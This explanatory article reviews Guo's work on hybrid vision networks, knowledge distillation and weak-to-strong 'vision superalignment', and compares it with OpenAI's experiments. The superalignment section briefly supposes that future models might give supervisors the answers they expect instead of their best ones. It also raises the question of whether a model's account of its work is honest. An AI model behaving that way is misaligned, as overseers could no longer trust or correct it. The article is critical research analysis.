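Later hybrids still combined convolution with self-attention but often dropped attention from the early stages. FastViT uses it only in the last of its four stages, if at all. When Vasu and colleagues tested a small version of the network with attention only in the last stage, it reached 79.9% accuracy and took 1.5 milliseconds to run on a phone. Adding attention to the third stage raised accuracy to 81.0% but more than doubled the time, to 3.7 milliseconds. Using larger convolution filters instead,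 with attention still only in the last stage, was a much better trade-off, giving 80.6% accuracy in 1.6 milliseconds.

Apple has since used this layout in systems that answer questions about images. These vision-language models need high resolution to read text in documents and charts, which increases the computation needed for self-attention. *FastVLM* (Vasu, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder with three convolutional stages followed by two attention stages. On a MacBook, it processed an image in 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 47.2 for a standard large vision transformer that had the same average score on 38 tasks. FastViT is also the hybrid among the four image encoders that *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) compares in models that control robots.

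Many of the largest vision-language models use nearly plain vision transformers instead of hybrids like CMT. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, give SigLIP-2 and Qwen3-VL as examples, but acknowledge that hybrids often do better on benchmarks of moderate size. In their own results, the small version of ViT-5, a plain transformer with five years of improvements, scores 82.2% on ImageNet with 4.7 billion FLOPs, less than CMT-S scored in 2021 with 4.0 billion. The appeal of plain transformers is that they scale up well and closely resemble language models.

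CMT now serves mainly as a baseline. *A Lightweight Convolution and Vision Transformer integrated model with Multi-scale Self-attention Mechanism* (2025) introduces SAEViT, a newer hybrid, and reports that its smallest version runs faster than CMT's on a laptop GPU.

*What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested both of Guo's designs among 64 backbones trained from scratch for a tree-pruning robot. The robot has to work out which pixels belong to a tree and how far away they are. A small CMT came 18th and Hire-MLP 40th, although Hire-MLP had nearly four times as many weights. Hire-MLP labelled almost everything as tree, as did 24 other networks. Hybrids had the highest median score of any group, at 0.600, while networks based on MLPs or other substitutes for attention had a median of 0.496. Wave-MLP, which Guo co-authored, was the best of that second group,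 in 20th place.

This is weak evidence about any single network. Lin and colleagues trained each one only once and tested it on five computer-generated scenes, so Hire-MLP might not fail in a second run. They also skipped pretraining, which most developers would use. The poor results of the earliest MLP networks are harder to attribute to chance, since MLP-Mixer and two of its contemporaries took three of the last four places.

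All-MLP networks are also used outside ordinary image recognition, in tasks with small inputs and little time to process them. In particle physics, *Transformer-based machine learning using low-level calorimeter signals for collimated photon identification* (2026) includes an MLP-Mixer with one mixing layer as a lightweight alternative to attention. Physicists have begun to explore such networks for triggers, the systems that select within moments which collisions to record. MLP-Mixer accepts only one input size, but this probably matters little for a detector, which has a fixed set of cells.

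*Distributed Inference of Mixers via Pipelined Lookup-table Encoding* (2026) covers forecasting networks that cut a series of measurements into patches and mix them much as MLP-Mixer does. One of these, TTM, also reshapes its data into fewer patches with more features each, similar to how Hire-MLP joins the features of neighbouring patches into a longer list.

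## What did Guo's work on teacher and student models contribute to superalignment?

Guo and colleagues showed in several tests that a strong image model can learn from a weaker model's labels and become more accurate than the weaker model. OpenAI had already found this effect, mainly in language models. Guo's group also proposed a new training method, which did slightly better than existing ones. Their boldest claim is that this kind of training can beat training on a full set of true labels, but in the tests supporting that claim, the strong model had the true labels too.

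### Knowledge distillation

In knowledge distillation, a "student" network, usually a small one, learns from a larger "teacher". The true label for a photograph of a truck is simply "truck", but a teacher might give truck a probability of 0.8, car 0.15 and everything else 0.05. These probabilities, called soft labels, contain the extra information that trucks look a little like cars. Students often learn from both kinds of label. Training then reduces an error score, or loss, of the form

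$$L = \lambda\,\text{CE}(p^s, y) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{KL}(p^s, p^t),$$

where $p^s$ and $p^t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, $y$ is the true label and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The cross-entropy, CE, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gives the true class. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 3 for a probability of 0.05. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. "Hint-based" methods also train the student to reproduce the teacher's internal features.

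Guo's first work on distillation dealt with object detectors. Earlier methods mostly copied the teacher's features only around objects, because researchers assumed the background would add noise. In *Distilling Object Detectors via Decoupled Features*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2021) found that copying only the background helped about as much as copying only the objects. Object features helped the detector place boxes more accurately, while background features reduced false detections in the background.

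Their method measures the student's errors in the two regions separately and gives the background four times the weight, because errors there are smaller and would otherwise have little effect. On COCO, it raised a ResNet-50 detector from 37.4% to 40.9% mean average precision, close to the 41.3% of its ResNet-152 teacher. Most of the gain came from distillation in general, since copying one set of features without separating the regions already gave 40.1%. Separating them gave 40.4%.

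Guo then shared first authorship with Zhiwei Hao on *VanillaKD* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which questioned whether elaborate distillation methods are worth using. It compared them with the original method, which uses only the teacher's output probabilities. When ResNet-34 taught ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the original method was 1.41 points behind the best newer one under the old training settings, but only 0.06 points behind with longer training and a different optimiser. On CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training images in 100 classes, better training did not close the gap, and for one pair of networks the gap grew from 1.31 to 2.17 points. Hao and Guo use the term "small data pitfall" to mean that an improvement on a small dataset may nearly vanish on a large one.

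Hint-based methods did worst in their ImageNet tests, and they have particular trouble when teacher and student are different kinds of network. In one CIFAR-100 test in *One-for-All* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a small transformer that learned this way from a convolutional teacher was right only 24% of the time, compared with 73% without a teacher. *One-for-All* instead attaches extra classifiers at several depths of the student and trains each to match the teacher's final output. That output consists of class probabilities, which mean the same thing in any network, unlike internal features. Developers remove the extra classifiers after training, so the finished student is no slower.

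This method beat the best alternative by up to 8 points on CIFAR-100, but by only 0.06 to 0.71 points on ImageNet. The difference looks like another case of the small data pitfall, which some of the same researchers had named five months earlier.

### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment

In superalignment, the teacher is weaker than the student, which reverses the usual relationship. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this works less well if people can't judge the answers, for example because a model has written a million lines of complicated code.

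To study the problem without a superhuman model, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI let a weak model play the part of the human supervisor. They first trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger, pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find out how well it could do. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

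$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on true labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels were as good as true ones. The strong model might do better than its supervisor because it already learned a lot about the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to bring out that knowledge.

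On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Strong models usually recovered only about 10% of it when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies align models in practice.

A strong model can also learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own answer:

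$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f}).$$

Here $f$ is the strong model's probabilities, $f_w$ the weak model's, and $\hat{f}$ the strong model's own answer treated as if it were certain. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.5 early in training, or to 0.75 for the largest models. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the method raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse when the student was small.

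### The adaptive loss

In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo and colleagues argue that one fixed $\alpha$ is too crude, because sometimes the weak model is right and sometimes the strong one is. They replace it with a weight $\beta$ that the computer works out for each image:

$$\beta = \frac{\exp(\text{CE}(f, \hat{f}))}{\exp(\text{CE}(f, \hat{f})) + \exp(\text{CE}(f, \hat{f}_w))},$$

where $\hat{f}_w$ is the weak model's top choice. The aim is for the student to rely on its own prediction when it is confident and on the teacher when it isn't.

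The formula in the paper does the reverse. Let $p$ be the probability that the student gives its own top choice and $q$ the probability that it gives the teacher's. Since cross-entropy is minus a logarithm, the two exponentials are simply $1/p$ and $1/q$, and the formula reduces to

$$\beta = \frac{q}{p+q}.$$

If the student assigns a probability of 0.9 to its own choice and 0.05 to the teacher's, $\beta$ is 0.05/0.95, so the student's confident answer gets a weight of about 5% and the teacher's gets 95%. If the probabilities are closer, at 0.45 and 0.40, the student's answer gets 47%. Its weight cannot exceed 50%, because a model's top choice is by definition at least as probable as any other.

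This could be an error in the written formula rather than in the experiments. With $\exp(\text{CE}(f, \hat{f}_w))$ in the numerator, the confident student would get 95% of the weight, as intended. The paper's appendix mentions a "threshold", with values such as 0.5 and 8, that does not appear in the formula, so the code may well differ from it. If the experiments used the formula as written, the method gave the student the least weight in the cases it was meant for.

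### Accuracy with and without true labels

The most informative test used ImageNet. The teacher was a ResNet-50 with 80.36% accuracy, and the student was ViT-B, a larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. The student reached 83.53% when trained on true labels alone.

| Training method | Teacher's labels only | Share of gap recovered | Teacher's and true labels |
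|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 82.32% | 62% | 83.62% |
| OpenAI's confidence loss | 82.38% | 64% | 83.70% |
| Adaptive loss | 82.51% | 68% | 83.86% |

The student outperformed its teacher with every method in the table. The adaptive loss scored 0.19 points higher than ordinary distillation, a difference of 95 validation images. Guo and colleagues report averages of three runs for CIFAR-100 but don't give the number of runs for this test, so chance might account for some of the difference.

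Guo and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method does better than fine-tuning strong models on whole datasets. This is true of the students that scored 83.86%, against 83.53% for fine-tuning, but they learned from the true labels as well as the teacher's. In superalignment, the supervisor has no true labels to give. Guo and colleagues also ran seven tests with the teacher's labels alone, five on CIFAR-100 and one each on ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. In all seven, the student scored lower than the same network trained on true labels, recovering between 58% and 89% of the gap between the teacher and that network.

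Even these figures may be too favourable, because the student may have received better labels than the teacher's score of 80.36% suggests. The teacher, a ResNet-50, seems to have labelled the same ImageNet photographs it had trained on, and networks are usually more accurate on such images. Burns and colleagues had their weak model label examples it had not trained on, but Guo and colleagues describe no such precaution.

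The adaptive loss also had a smaller advantage on larger datasets. When the student learned from the teacher's labels alone, the adaptive loss beat ordinary distillation by 0.21 to 1.35 points on CIFAR-100, 0.42 on iNaturalist and 0.19 on ImageNet. This fits Hao and Guo's earlier warning, but the tests used different networks, so dataset size may not be the reason.

The paper's other tests are less relevant to superalignment. In one, Guo and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels, either at random or by swapping similar classes, such as trucks and cars. The adaptive loss did not improve top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and improved it by at most 0.81 points on CIFAR-100. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them harder to deal with than uniformly random errors. Random errors tend to cancel out, so a student is less likely to learn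 them than consistent ones.

### Can image classification stand in for superalignment?

One advantage of image classification as a test is that a model can be pretrained without labels, as the ViT-B in the ImageNet test was, so the right answers aren't in its pretraining data. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks researchers give them, which may make it unusually easy to bring out what they have learned. Superhuman knowledge that no one has written down might be harder to bring out.

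Burns and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind, though only as a side test. AlexNet, a 2012 network with 56.6% accuracy, labelled ImageNet photographs for a vision transformer pretrained without labels. The transformer reached 64.2%, which closed 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the 74.9% the transformer reached with true labels. Guo and colleagues weren't the first to find weak-to-strong generalization in image models, but they tested it on more datasets and networks.

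The student in Guo's ImageNet test recovered a higher share of its potential lead over its teacher, 68%, but the task was easier. That potential lead was only 3 points, compared with 18 for the student that learned from AlexNet. Both are far smaller than the gap that worries people about superhuman AI, where the supervisor might not understand what the model is doing at all.

Guo and colleagues justify using image models partly by noting that networks had overtaken people on ImageNet by 2015. But "superhuman" here means matching human-written labels more often than people do. People can still check whether a photograph shows a truck, and nothing in the task rewards the network for misleading them. It is much harder to check whether a program has a hidden flaw or whether a model's account of its work is honest. The poor results on chatbot preferences also suggest that success at classification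 may not carry over to other tasks.

Another difference is that future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, because they learn from human writing. Such a model could give its supervisors the answer they expect instead of the best one it can produce. ViT-B had no comparable training in predicting ResNet-50's mistakes, so the test may make superalignment look easier than it is.

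Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found another limit while studying models that handle both images and text. In *Robust SuperAlignment*, they report that the standard weak-to-strong method works on ordinary images but typically falls short on adversarial ones, which someone has altered to fool the model.

### The role of pretraining

Much of the student's success may come from its pretraining rather than from the loss. Ordinary distillation already recovered 62% of the gap on ImageNet, so the adaptive loss accounts for only the last 6 percentage points.

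Theory offers some support for this view. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a simplified model in which the student is an arrow $w$ in a space with $d$ dimensions, and the truth is another arrow, $v_*$. An arrow that starts in a random direction has an overlap with the truth of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. For the hard tasks they consider, with a number of examples proportional to $d$, such a student learns almost nothing, even from true labels. Pretraining can start it close enough to the truth for the weak labels to help. In that region,

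$$\langle \nabla L(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \;\geq\; \mu \lVert w - v_* \rVert^2 - \varphi \lVert w - v_* \rVert.$$

The left side measures how strongly training on weak labels pulls the student towards the truth. On the right, $\mu$ is the strength of the useful signal and $\varphi$ bounds the bias that the supervisor's errors add. The right side is positive only while the student is further than $\varphi/\mu$ from the truth. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls, and a worse supervisor makes it stall sooner. A better loss might reduce this problem, but the result does not cover losses that include the student's own predictions, as Guo's does.

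Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions did not outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining went on.

However, a student does not always need pretraining to beat its teacher. The CIFAR-100 students in Guo's paper apparently did so after starting from scratch, though the teachers' familiarity with the training images may have helped. Yao and colleagues accept that the effect can have other causes, such as the network's design, and limit their argument to large language models. More pretraining may also reduce the benefit of using a special method. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) introduces such a method for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. According to the paper's abstract, the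 gains are most reliable when pretraining is limited.

### Guo's statements on AI safety

*Vision Superalignment* is mainly about performance, and its conclusion is about making vision models more capable. Guo and colleagues mention the need to "control, evaluate, and optimize" very capable models, but they define the goal of superalignment as getting such models to learn as much as possible from human input. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, warn that superhuman AI could cause catastrophic harm if people misuse it or fail to align it, and they list ways in which their own experiment differs from the real problem. Guo and colleagues discuss neither subject, and they make no proposals about regulation or how companies should develop AI.

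Guo's other public descriptions of this research don't mention safety either. The thesis abstract presents distillation as a way to make AI more accessible and sustainable. Guo's Hugging Face profile lists efficient network design, self-supervised learning (training without human labels) and large vision and language models as interests. Short profiles and abstracts rarely include opinions, so Guo's views on AI risk and governance remain unknown.
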